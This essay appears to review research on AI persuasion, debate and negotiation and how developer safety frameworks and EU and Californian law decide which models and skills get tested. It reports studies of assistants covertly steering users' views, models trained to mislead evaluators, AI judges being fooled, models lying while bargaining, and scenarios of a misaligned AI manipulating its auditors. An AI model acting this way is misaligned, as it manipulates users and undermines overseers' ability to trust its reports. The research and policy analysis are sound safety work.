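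Whether AI is superhuman at persuasion thus depends partly on whether getting someone to listen counts as part of the skill. Tadepalli calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because the participants have agreed in advance to pay attention. Linch uses a very broad definition that includes winning attention, building relationships and starting movements, and puts current AI between the median person and the median professional, such as a salesperson making a sale. Linch's later essay, *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026), places AI between expert and peak human level in laboratory conversations, and between median and professional level in the real world. These estimates are one person's judgements, based partly on an impression that companies in persuasion-heavy industries have not adopted AI unusually fast.

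Cost estimates also suggest that attention is the scarce resource. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, cites a calculation by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI conversations cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The AI's words cost almost nothing, yet the saving is about half at most, so most of the money evidently goes on reaching people.

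### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

The best direct evidence on how often persuasive conversations arise comes from a field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers built an AI assistant with web search, voice input and a phone version, and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups.

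For one group, the assistant spent eight weeks quietly arguing against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It was told to raise the subject only when a conversation offered a natural opening, and at most once per conversation. The other two groups used the same assistant without those instructions. At the end, one of these two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

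The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers estimated the effects on votes for a proposed payment of $1,500 a month at 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

Basic income seldom came up, although the researchers had chosen it because it connects to many everyday topics, such as jobs and money. They paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week, or eighty in all, but the assistant mentioned basic income in an average of only 3.0 conversations when arguing in favour and 1.8 when arguing against. After five weeks, two-thirds of the group had not encountered the subject. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, but 40% still never encountered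 it.

Velez and colleagues attribute the small effect mainly to this lack of openings, but that can't be the only reason. If the assistant had no influence on the 40% who never encountered the subject, its effect on the other 60% was 0.034 / 0.6, or about 0.06 standard deviations. That is still a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. Passing remarks persuade weakly, as one would expect if persuasion depends on volume. The models were capable of persuading more strongly. Before the main test, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, and a similar hidden instruction moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations.

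These results are reassuring about the risk of an AI company secretly tilting public opinion. To have much effect, the company would have to argue openly, and Velez and colleagues point out that regulators could address open persuasion more easily and that it might drive customers away. The results are less reassuring about chatbots whose users come to them to discuss the subject, such as an investment adviser or a companion.

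*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes work suggesting that people are more easily persuaded when they think an argument comes from a machine. Participants debated questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to another person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Tomaino explains that many people regard an AI's position as fixed, so they see little point in trying to change it. Few people have strong feelings about exercise times, and the effect may be smaller on topics where they do.

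### Stronger persuasion and fewer targets

The first of two main replies to the argument from missing effects is that experiments may understate what models can do. Researchers can't ethically let a model impersonate a trauma victim, threaten someone or cultivate a friendship for months, and Akbulut and colleagues avoided real harm for the same reason. Linch thinks real attempts at harmful persuasion wouldn't have these limits, and notes that GPT-4o ranked higher against human users in a covert experiment on Reddit than in OpenAI's own tests.

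This is a good reason to treat the laboratory scores as lower bounds. It is a weaker explanation for the missing effects, because foreign influence operations also have no ethical limits and, on the evidence Tadepalli cites, have achieved very little. But OpenAI published the first of those reports in 2024, and today's models are far stronger. The UK AI Security Institute, which helped run both sets of British experiments, still regards the real-world impact as uncertain.

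The other reply is that serious harm may not require persuading many people. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes an AI that targets one person, that person's close allies and nearly all the information they see. The researchers behind the contest with human experts mention the people who audit AI systems as possible targets. Linch considers persuasion a key capability in many of the earliest routes to an AI takeover. Low response rates don't protect an auditor or a company director who works with an AI every day, because they have already agreed to talk to it.

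That scenario needs a very capable system that can plan a campaign and control much of what its target reads, so it is mainly a worry about frontier models, which developers already test. With a weak model, fraud is more plausible. If a fraudster used Finch to send 100,000 messages and 1.7% of people replied, the result would be 1,700 conversations. A political campaign would gain almost nothing from them, but the fraudster would make a good living if one in a hundred ended with someone handing over their savings.

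No one knows how often such conversations would succeed. The participants in these experiments had nothing to lose by changing their opinion, or stood to lose only a small bonus, and people are presumably more careful with their savings. High-stakes persuasion is hard to test ethically.

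## Strategic argument and negotiation

The participants in most persuasion experiments knew little about the subject and had nobody to rebut the AI. Persuading such people is a different ability from beating an informed opponent who argues back, such as a rival debater or a buyer who knows the market. Convincing a judge of a false conclusion, for instance that a faulty program works, is a third ability. A single persuasion score combines all three, even though a model could be strong at one and poor at the others.

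A model can persuade an uninformed listener by making many plausible claims, even if some are wrong. An informed opponent will point out mistakes, conceal information and exploit any early concession. Finch, the invented sales model, might talk many customers into bad purchases and still lose a price negotiation with a professional buyer. A judge is trying to find the truth and may have time to check claims. To mislead a judge, a model has to make errors the judge can't catch, though it need not know they are errors. If training rewards whatever judges accept, a model can learn to write in a way that hides its mistakes.

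This matters most when people rely on an AI system to explain or defend its own work. When a company asks a coding agent whether the code the agent just wrote is secure, most of the company's evidence comes from the agent. If the agent is better at arguing that its code is secure than at writing secure code, the company will approve faulty programs. A weak model with this skill could be worse than a strong model with the same skill, because more of the work it defended would be faulty.

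Some evidence suggests that skill in argument can exist without related skills. De Wynter and Yuan (2025), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, had people debate GPT-4 Turbo and ChatGPT. Professional annotators, who did not know that some debaters were AI, rated 51% of the AI's arguments as particularly good, against 31% of the humans'. Other models scored the same debates, and their agreement with the annotators was little better than chance. The contrast between arguing and judging arguments is weaker because different models did each task. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also reports that reasoning models playing the hidden-role game Among Us are often better at deceiving than at detecting deception.

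### What an Elo rating measures

Researchers often turn the results of contests between models into Elo ratings, the system behind the earlier comparison of Stockfish with Magnus Carlsen. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, that player's expected share of wins is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Suppose debating model A has a rating of 1,200 and model B has 1,000. The rating difference d is 200, so the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.316), which means A should win about 76% of their debates.

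The 200-point lead doesn't show how either model compares with people. Adding 1,000 points to both ratings would change no prediction. Evaluators have to include humans in the same pool to make that comparison. If an expert wins fifteen of twenty debates against A, the expert's rating comes out at about 1,390 and A is well below expert level. If the expert wins only five, the rating is about 1,010 and A is well above expert level.

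Many published ratings compare models only with other models. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), for example, had every model debate every other model and converted the results into each one's chance of beating an average model in a debate.

### Debates against people

In February 2019, IBM's Project Debater debated preschool subsidies with champion debater Harish Natarajan for 25 minutes, and the audience judged Natarajan the winner (Fortune, 2019). Project Debater mostly retrieved its arguments from existing text, while the debating systems that followed it were language models, which write their own.

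Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating?*, rated people and models in one Elo pool using 200 debates in Chinese. The ten human debaters were experienced and had two days to prepare each motion. Three experienced debate judges voted on the result of each debate. The researchers' system used four copies of a model to research, plan, write and review each speech, and its best versions performed about as well as the humans.

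A later test used a single model without such a team. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) entered Llama 3.1 405B in 100 six-turn debates against 20 experienced human debaters. Five people rated each anonymised debate. Llama won 51.2% of the time and ranked 6th of the 21 debaters on average score. It generally scored higher than the humans for clarity, confidence and formality, but about the same for evidence, originality and how convincing it was.

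So Llama, which was among the best models in 2024 but is now far below the frontier, can debate as well as experienced humans. It was not superhuman, since five people scored higher. The result is not evidence of an isolated skill either, because Llama's general ability was also high for its time and no weaker or stronger model took part. The earlier contest with elite debaters can't provide that comparison, because it measured how much each side changed a listener's views, and the debaters never argued against the AI.

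*A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (2025) provides weaker evidence for the claim in its title. The system won 17 of 20 simulated rounds, but humans contributed only a prepared opening case, and the judge was Google's Gemini. Models can be biased judges of such contests. In the debates that de Wynter and Yuan collected, model judges picked the AI debater as the winner 62% of the time on average, compared with 37% for human annotators.

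### Bargaining over price and terms

Negotiation is easier to score than debate because the result is a sum of money, so nobody has to judge it. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses exercises from business school courses. Two negotiators exchange messages for up to six rounds, and each has a private limit beyond which it would do better to walk away. The "pie" is how much more a deal is worth to the two sides combined than walking away. If a seller would accept at least $80,000 and a buyer would pay up to $100,000, the pie is $20,000, and a price of $92,000 gives the seller 60% of it.

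The researchers started with 326 chat models and ended with 13, mostly by removing models that could not close a sensible deal or walk away from an impossible one. Every model then bargained with every other in both roles. The researchers estimated a skill θ for each model, such that, when speaking order and roles are balanced, a model's expected share of the pie against an opponent is

1 / (1 + e^(−(θ₁ − θ₂)))

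This is the Elo formula on another scale, with a share of the money in place of a chance of winning. The table shows five of the 13 models and each one's expected share against Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small, fast Google model.

| Model | Rank, price only | Share, price only | Rank, several issues | Share, several issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 | 61% | 4 | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4 | 51% | 10 | 46% |
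| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 50% | 5 | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7 | 50% | 7 | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 | 42% | 1 | 54% |

Weaker models outrank a stronger one in negotiations over price alone. Claude Opus 4.5 was Anthropic's best model when it came out, yet Gemini 2.5 Flash would take about 58% of the value being divided when negotiating against it (95% interval roughly 55 to 61%). The older GPT-4.1 would take slightly more, although it seldom calculated the value of a complex deal correctly. Formatting errors don't explain the result, because Claude Opus 4.5 made far fewer of them in the price negotiations than in the multi-issue ones, where it ranked first.

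This is direct evidence that bargaining skill can differ from general ability, but it doesn't show an isolated skill in a weak model. Gemini 2.5 Flash was only in the middle of the field, so the result is surprising mostly because Claude Opus 4.5 haggled so badly. Opus may have been unwilling, rather than unable, to press its advantage. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lied in about half of its price negotiations and still came 12th, so willingness to lie is not enough to bargain well.

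Only GPT-5 was tested against people, who were business students at the end of a negotiation course. In 68 negotiations over the price of a property, GPT-5 won 60.3% of the value at stake on average. In 40 negotiations over a job offer, for which the students had received extra coaching, the students won 53.8%, but their lead could be due to chance. GPT-5 was always the buyer of the property, so part of its lead in those negotiations may have come from the role.

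GPT-5 appears in both sets of results, so they can be compared loosely, though the price scenarios differed. It took about 60% from the students and would be expected to take 61% from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which suggests that the small model haggles about as well as a trained student. That would be respectable for a cheap model but far from superhuman.

The ranking changed again when Zhu and colleagues gave all 13 models two software modules, one that tracked the other side's likely preferences and one that planned each round. On deals with several issues, Grok 3 rose from third to first and finished clearly ahead of the much newer GPT-5.2.

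### Strength within a company's models and between companies

In other experiments, the stronger model won. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models bought and sold belongings for 69 employees in an office marketplace. Some versions of the market randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The average price was about $20. The people represented by Haiku did not notice their disadvantage. They rated the fairness of their deals 4.06 on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant fair to both sides, and those represented by Opus rated theirs 4.05.

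Both models came from Anthropic, which may be why strength decided the outcome. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer who knew the likely demand for a product bargained over quantity and payment with a seller who did not. Among OpenAI's models, replacing GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini as the buyer lowered its share from 37.9% to 35.2%. Between companies, a model's strength did not reliably predict how well it negotiated. Alibaba's best Qwen model kept 27% of the value when it sold to other companies' best models, while Google's best model kept 48%.

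General ability still helped models avoid the worst deals. The weakest group accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, and the strongest group never did. Liang and Xu scored the models against the theoretically optimal strategy rather than against people, so these figures don't show how the models compare with humans.

The pattern within companies has exceptions too. In a house-price exercise, *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found that human negotiators settled at about $230,000, the middle of the range that both sides could accept. GPT-4.1-mini tended to settle at $225,000, the seller's minimum, whichever side it was on. The smaller GPT-4.1-nano settled at about $228,500. Settling near the middle suggests balance more than strength, though, since $225,000 is the best price a buyer could get.

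Instructions can also affect how well a model negotiates. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) invited 253 people to write instructions for a bargaining agent, then ran about 120,000 negotiations between the agents. All the agents used GPT-4o-mini, so they would all have the same score on a general capability index. Yet agents with warm instructions reached more deals, while those with dominant instructions claimed more value when they reached one. Anthropic found no clear benefit from telling its agents to be aggressive, but its employees gave their instructions in a short interview and were not competing for a prize.

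### Games of alliance and hidden roles

In Diplomacy, seven players command the powers of Europe before the First World War. They negotiate in private, nothing binds them to their promises, and they all move at once. Meta's system Cicero, announced in 2022, played anonymously in an online league and finished in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game. It combined a planning program with a language model of under three billion parameters. Like Stockfish, Cicero was designed for its particular skill, and it negotiated better than most human players but could do almost nothing else.

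Later work has mostly compared models with each other. *DipLLM* (2025) tested a fine-tuned language model against Cicero, but in a version of the game without messages, which measures planning and not negotiation. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) kept the messages and had each model play France in 20 games against the same set of opposing models, with three rounds of negotiation. It also tested two of the models, OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, without negotiation. o3 scored 3.1 points more than Kimi K2 without messages, a statistically significant lead, but only 0.65 points more with them, a difference that could easily have been chance.

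Kimi K2 may have made up for weaker planning by negotiating well, or o3's promises to other players may have held it back. With only 20 games, the apparent change could also be chance. The weaker planner did not overtake the stronger one, and no people played, so the result is only a hint. It is worth following up, and testing a model cost only $15 to $250.

Mafia is a game of hidden roles, in which a few players secretly belong to the mafia and the others try to vote them out. In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) had copies of GPT-4o play 35 games with ten players each, two of them mafia, and compared these with 28 games played by paid online workers. GPT-4 Turbo read the transcripts, with the roles removed, and guessed who the mafia were. It identified at least one mafia member in 52% of the readings of AI games and 59% of the readings of human games, compared with about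 38% and 40% for random guessing. Kao and colleagues conclude that the AI players deceive better than people.

The evidence is too thin for that conclusion. The detector read each game several times, stopping at a different day each time, which gave 111 AI transcripts and 87 human ones. Even if these were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 7 points, larger than the difference itself. The AI players wrote 110 words per message and the humans wrote 6, so the detector was reading two very different kinds of text. The detector was also a model, but the question was how well the players could fool people.

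### Making a judge accept a false conclusion

In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues showed how a model can learn to mislead its evaluators without anyone intending it. They trained models using human approval of their answers to difficult reading and programming questions. The models became better at convincing evaluators that their answers were right, but not at answering correctly, so the evaluators approved more wrong answers.

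One proposed remedy is to have a second AI system argue the other side. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this with 507 people and ten scientific topics that few of them knew, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. In the main comparison, each person chose between a true and a false statement before and after a discussion. Some read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements. Others questioned a single copy assigned to defend either the true or the false statement.

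The debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With the single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change. The adviser may have been as good at leading people to the false statement as to the true one, or it may have hardly influenced anyone. Measuring the ability to mislead requires the results for false statements alone. In a related experiment, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges reached 70.1% accuracy on claims about COVID-19 after a debate between models.

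AI judges were easier to mislead. In Carro and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 4 chose correctly 84.4% of the time before hearing a single adviser and 76.6% afterwards. Gemma 3 4B, a small free model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5% after a debate, even though one of the two debaters argued for the correct answer. A developer who uses a small model to check a larger one's work may therefore get worse answers by showing it the larger model's arguments. The paper also describes two training experiments from 2026. In one, debate training improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge model's weaknesses. In the other, debate training reduced gaming of the scoring compared with a standard method.

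*Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025) uses a measure that helps test whether a weak model could be unusually good at misleading. It calls a model "deceptive" if it convinces the judge more often than it is right. A model that answers 50% of questions correctly but persuades the judge 80% of the time has a gap of 30 percentage points. When two models debated questions about images, the more accurate models won more often, roughly in line with their accuracy. When a single model advised the judge, some inaccurate models convinced the judge far more often than they were correct. One would expect this pattern from a weak model with a strong ability to mislead, but the judges were also models and may have been too easy to persuade.

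A weak model may defend a false conclusion more persuasively than a strong model that has been told to lie. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models argue more persuasively for positions they already favour, and a weak model is more likely to favour a false one. Tests that assign false conclusions to knowledgeable models could miss this.

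Misleading a judge lacks a sound human comparison. Frontier models have been compared with champions and professionals at persuading a listener, and for beating an opponent there are at least comparisons with experienced debaters and business students. No humans argued in the experiments by Carro and colleagues, so the results don't show whether a person in the AI's place would have misled more or fewer people. The closest comparison is a 2025 study by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet and paid volunteers tried to steer people towards right or wrong answers in a quiz. The model was more successful at both. But the volunteers were not experts, and a quiz-taker weighing a stranger's advice is in a different position from an engineer deciding whether to approve a program. A sound comparison would have skilled people and models defend the same faulty work to the same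 experienced reviewers.

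## Which models and which skills safety frameworks test

Academic and government researchers ran most of the experiments on persuasion and argument, and they chose which models to test. Before a release, the developer usually chooses, following its own safety framework and, for the largest models, the law. Whether anyone would find an isolated skill depends on the trigger and the list of risks set before testing. The trigger determines which models get a full dangerous capability evaluation, and the list determines which skills the evaluators look for.

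When METR released *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, twelve developers had published a safety framework. Many weak models come from companies, universities and hobbyists without one. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have detailed frameworks and also release smaller models.

### How three developers choose models

Google DeepMind's rules apply to "frontier" models, which it defines partly as models whose general reasoning and agentic abilities come near or exceed those of Google's other models. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, sets out this procedure:

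1. Before a new frontier model first goes to users outside the company, evaluators test it against the capability thresholds. They may skip this for a small, low-risk release, for instance to a few trusted testers.
2. After further post-training, staff assess whether the new version has changed materially. They consider its origin, its size, the types of data it handles and its scores on general benchmarks. They may also run quick versions of the dangerous capability tests.
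3. They decide whether to repeat the full evaluation. They look for a meaningful gain in ability that could undermine the company's reasons for accepting the model's risks.

Checking after post-training makes sense, because GPT-4o became more persuasive during post-training between August 2024 and March 2025. The indicators are less suited to finding an isolated skill. If Finch were a Google model, its sales training would not change its origin, size, data types or general scores. Only the optional quick tests could reveal the new skill, and only if they included a long persuasive conversation.

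Google DeepMind says it "may" carry out the same assessment of changes for models below the frontier to see whether a full evaluation is necessary, but it is not obliged to. Staff would again rely largely on size and general benchmarks, the measures most likely to make a weak model look harmless.

In a review titled *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a staff member of the Centre for the Governance of AI welcomes the clearer procedure for reassessing new versions. The reviewer criticises the company's reliance on internal judgement, because outside experts take part only "as needed" and nobody has specified when they are needed.

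OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a broader trigger for testing. The company evaluates any new release or update that could plausibly cross a capability threshold, unless an earlier safeguards report already covers the risk. This includes every frontier model it plans to release and any change that makes an earlier assessment out of date, such as letting customers fine-tune a model. It also includes "distilled" models, which are usually small models trained to imitate a larger one, if their capabilities have increased unexpectedly and significantly.

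The rule for distilled models could apply to a weak model with an isolated skill, but someone would have to notice the unexpected increase in capability before running the evaluation that would measure it. OpenAI ordinarily expects a model derived from one below its "High" threshold to need no further safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that its capabilities have increased significantly. A general benchmark would not provide that reason if the increase were confined to an isolated skill.

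Anthropic's written policy covers the most models. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months on all its publicly deployed models, including small ones. It publishes a separate analysis between reports if it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly.

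A small Claude model with an isolated skill would not meet the condition for a separate analysis, so it would not be covered until the next regular report. That could take about seven months, because a report can describe the situation up to 30 days before publication and the next one can come six months later. Anthropic also publishes safety test results when it releases a new family of models, so the small model would probably still get some testing in the meantime.

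Anthropic also expects to analyse similar models together. This saves work, and it is safe if the strongest model in a group can do everything the weaker ones can. That assumption fails when a weaker model has an isolated skill that the strongest lacks.

### Compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers have mostly chosen a simpler trigger, the amount of computation used in training. A developer can estimate this before training starts, and it is harder to dispute than whether a capability gain is "meaningful".

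The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". A general-purpose model falls into this class by default if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Developers of other general-purpose models have lighter duties, mainly on documentation and copyright. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, mainly concerns other matters, such as postponing the rules for high-risk systems.

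Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model must show significant generality and be able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. A chess engine or a protein model therefore falls outside the Act's rules for general-purpose models, however much computation its training took. The Commission's power to designate smaller models doesn't change this, since it applies only to general-purpose ones. Google DeepMind's definition of a frontier model uses almost the same wording as the Act's definition.

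Other parts of the Act still apply to narrow systems. For example, it bans some harmful uses of AI to manipulate people, whatever the size of the model. A fraudster using Finch could break that rule. But the ban does not require anyone to measure how persuasive Finch is, so it would probably be enforced only after people had lost money.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, sets a threshold ten times as high, at 10²⁶ operations, and also covers only models designed for general use. According to Anthropic, the law requires frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and exempts smaller companies from unnecessary burdens.

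### A small model and the two thresholds

Llama 3.1 8B, the small model from the British persuasion experiments, is far from these thresholds. It has eight billion parameters and was trained on a little over 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token, which gives about 7.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

- 10²⁵ / (7.5 × 10²³) ≈ 13, so it is 13 times below the EU threshold.
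- 10²⁶ / (7.5 × 10²³) ≈ 133, so it is 133 times below California's.

Training the larger Llama 3.1 405B took about fifty times as much computation, or nearly 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU threshold but below California's. The small Llama was still more persuasive than the plain 405B model when a copy of GPT-4o chose the small model's replies. A regulator who went by training compute alone would have picked the less persuasive of the two for evaluation.

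The same experiments show that a compute threshold is a poor guide to how persuasive a model is. Each tenfold increase in training compute added an average of 1.59 points to the shift in opinion. A model exactly at the EU threshold, with 13.3 times the small Llama's training compute, would therefore be expected to shift opinion by only 1.59 × log₁₀(13.3), or about 1.8 points, more than a model trained with the small Llama's compute (1.2 to 2.4 points, given the uncertainty in the slope). The update to GPT-4o added about twice the 1.8 points.

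A training-compute threshold that separates models weakly in persuasion may still work well for other skills. Someone planning a long computer intrusion, for example, needs a model that can reason, write code and correct its own mistakes, and these abilities have all improved greatly with training compute. Legislators, however, had to choose one threshold to cover every risk.

### Systems made of several models

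Rules that apply to each model separately have a further problem with the small Llama, because its extra persuasiveness came from a system that combined it with a large model, GPT-4o. GPT-4o is probably above the EU threshold, although OpenAI has not disclosed its training compute. But a regulator who looked up the model that wrote the messages would have found one with only eight billion parameters.

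The system also used much of its extra computation after training, since writing twelve candidate replies took roughly twelve times as much computation as writing one. A threshold based on training compute doesn't count computation used after training.

The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) is part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary guide to meeting the AI Act's requirements. Developers who sign the code agree that their assessments should consider, as far as is reasonably foreseeable, the software a model may become part of and the computing resources available when it runs. Google DeepMind also tries to test the systems that people are likely to build with a model.

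Both approaches start from a model that is already covered. Neither would have required anyone to assess the small Llama, so the developer of the larger model would have to foresee its use as a judge of another model's replies. Testing the larger model by itself could easily miss this risk, because the same method did not improve GPT-4o's own replies.

One remedy would be to make whoever combines the models responsible for testing the result. OpenAI does something close to this for its own products. Its framework covers AI agents that substantially advance the capability frontier, even if only its own staff use them. A rule like this for everyone would cover many small businesses that have connected two models and pose no danger, so a regulator would need another criterion for deciding who must test.

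### How OpenAI dropped persuasion

A model that passes the trigger is tested only for the skills on the developer's list. Persuasion was on OpenAI's list until 15 April 2025, when the company published the second version of its framework. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* presents the changes as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. OpenAI now closely tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To qualify, a capability has to create a risk that meets all five of these criteria:

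1. Plausible: there is an identifiable path from the capability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm could mean thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
4. Net new: nobody could have caused the harm at the same scale and cost with the tools of 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or there is no feasible way to put it right.

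OpenAI stated that persuasion does not fit the criteria, but did not say which ones it fails. It argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and pointed to its work on standards and laws for showing where digital content comes from. It also bans the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigates influence operations. It said it would continue to study how persuasive its models are, but outside the framework.

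Severity is the most obvious obstacle, since a fraud that cost each victim $20,000 would need ten million victims to reach $200 billion. The fifth criterion is another obstacle, because persuasion usually does its damage gradually and some of that damage wears off, although money already sent is hard to recover.

The second criterion is a weaker reason for leaving persuasion out. Researchers can measure how much a conversation changes people's views and can compare models with professionals, but they cannot yet say how a 10-point shift on a survey translates into deaths or financial losses. The fourth criterion could support either leaving persuasion out or including it. Swindlers and propagandists deceived people without AI, but no one in 2021 could hold a hundred thousand tailored conversations at once for the price of some computing time.

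So OpenAI has a reasonable case that persuasion does not meet its definition of a severe risk, but that does not settle whether the company should measure it before each release. The framework has a second tier, research categories, for capabilities that do not meet its five criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. OpenAI commits to developing threat scenarios and better tests for these capabilities. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons into this tier in the same update, and could have done the same with persuasion.

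Persuasion can also contribute to harms that are still on the list. OpenAI's research category for long-range autonomy includes successful social engineering, or tricking people into revealing information or granting access. A model that persuades an employee to reveal a password has carried out part of a cyberattack. A hacking test that uses only a practice network with no people in it would miss that ability.

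The alternatives OpenAI prefers are also most useful for models it runs itself, because it can watch for influence operations on its own servers but not in models whose parameters people have downloaded. The measures it listed mostly concern politics, whereas in Google DeepMind's manipulation studies, finance was the area where Gemini did best against its comparison group.

The more persuasive version of GPT-4o appeared in March 2025, a month before OpenAI changed its framework. Independent researchers measured the increase in persuasiveness, but the new framework would not have required OpenAI to measure or report it. There is no evidence that the company knew of the increase when it decided on the change.

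### Persuasion returns for legal reasons

The subject reappeared in May 2026 in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that explains how the company meets its obligations in California and the EU. It lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four systemic risks. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its own approach.

The new document sets a much lower bar for severity. The risks it covers include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. At the $20,000 per victim assumed earlier, a fraud would reach the damage threshold with 50,000 victims instead of ten million, though prosecutors might not treat so many separate deceptions as one incident.

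OpenAI has not set levels of manipulative ability that would call for different safeguards. It has three tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and for loss of control, but for manipulation it has only a paragraph calling its approach exploratory. It considers monitoring after release a better answer to many of these risks than testing beforehand. A model could therefore become much more persuasive without crossing any threshold OpenAI has set.

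Monitoring can show what people actually do with a model, including whether anyone engages with the output, which no laboratory test can. But it works only after the model is in use, and fraud in private conversations is harder to spot than a coordinated campaign on social media. Monitoring and laboratory tests provide different information, so a developer doesn't have to choose between them.

### Google DeepMind's threshold and the EU code

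Google DeepMind has kept manipulation in its main framework, with a capability threshold for it. A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in identified high-stakes contexts. It must also be reasonable to expect that this could cause additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

The definition captures the danger better than a general persuasion score would, because it includes behaviour as well as opinion and concerns high-stakes situations. But it contains no numbers, so an evaluator has to decide which contexts count, how large a change is "substantial", and how many people it must affect. Google DeepMind's studies found that success in one subject did not strongly predict success in another, so the choice of contexts could determine whether a model reaches the threshold.

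The company calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially. It recommends protecting the files of any model that reaches the threshold from theft by criminals and insiders, but it doesn't recommend the costlier precautions it wants for models that could automate AI research. It reasons that manipulation causes harm relatively slowly and that society can defend itself.

For some other risks, Google DeepMind has added lower thresholds that call for proportionate precautions before a model becomes capable of severe harm. One covers CBRN weapons, and another covers a model's ability to understand its situation and evade basic oversight. Manipulation has no lower threshold, so a model that could defraud thousands of people without causing harm on a "severe" scale would not reach any manipulation threshold.

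The EU code goes further by setting a minimum list of risks. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers who follow the code must always assess CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. A developer who signs the code must therefore assess manipulation even if it fails the company's own criteria.

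The EU's list is the stronger rule about which skills to test, but it applies only to general-purpose models with systemic risk, and the small Llama falls below the threshold for that category by a factor of 13.

### The frameworks compared

Anthropic, like OpenAI, has one document for its voluntary policy and another for legal compliance. The voluntary policy has four thresholds, including two for chemical and biological weapons but none for persuasion or hacking. It mentions manipulation mainly as something a misaligned AI system might do to its users or developers. The compliance document covers both harmful manipulation and cyberattacks, according to Anthropic (2026). Anthropic's December 2025 announcement about complying with the Californian law did not mention manipulation, so the company may have added the subject to satisfy the EU code.

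| Framework | Which models | Persuasion | Other skills and risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | New frontier models, and later versions with a material gain. Checks on weaker models are optional | Exploratory threshold | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, AI research, evading oversight |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | Any deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold | Removed in April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement |
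| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Models covered by Californian and EU law | Listed, without levels | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control |
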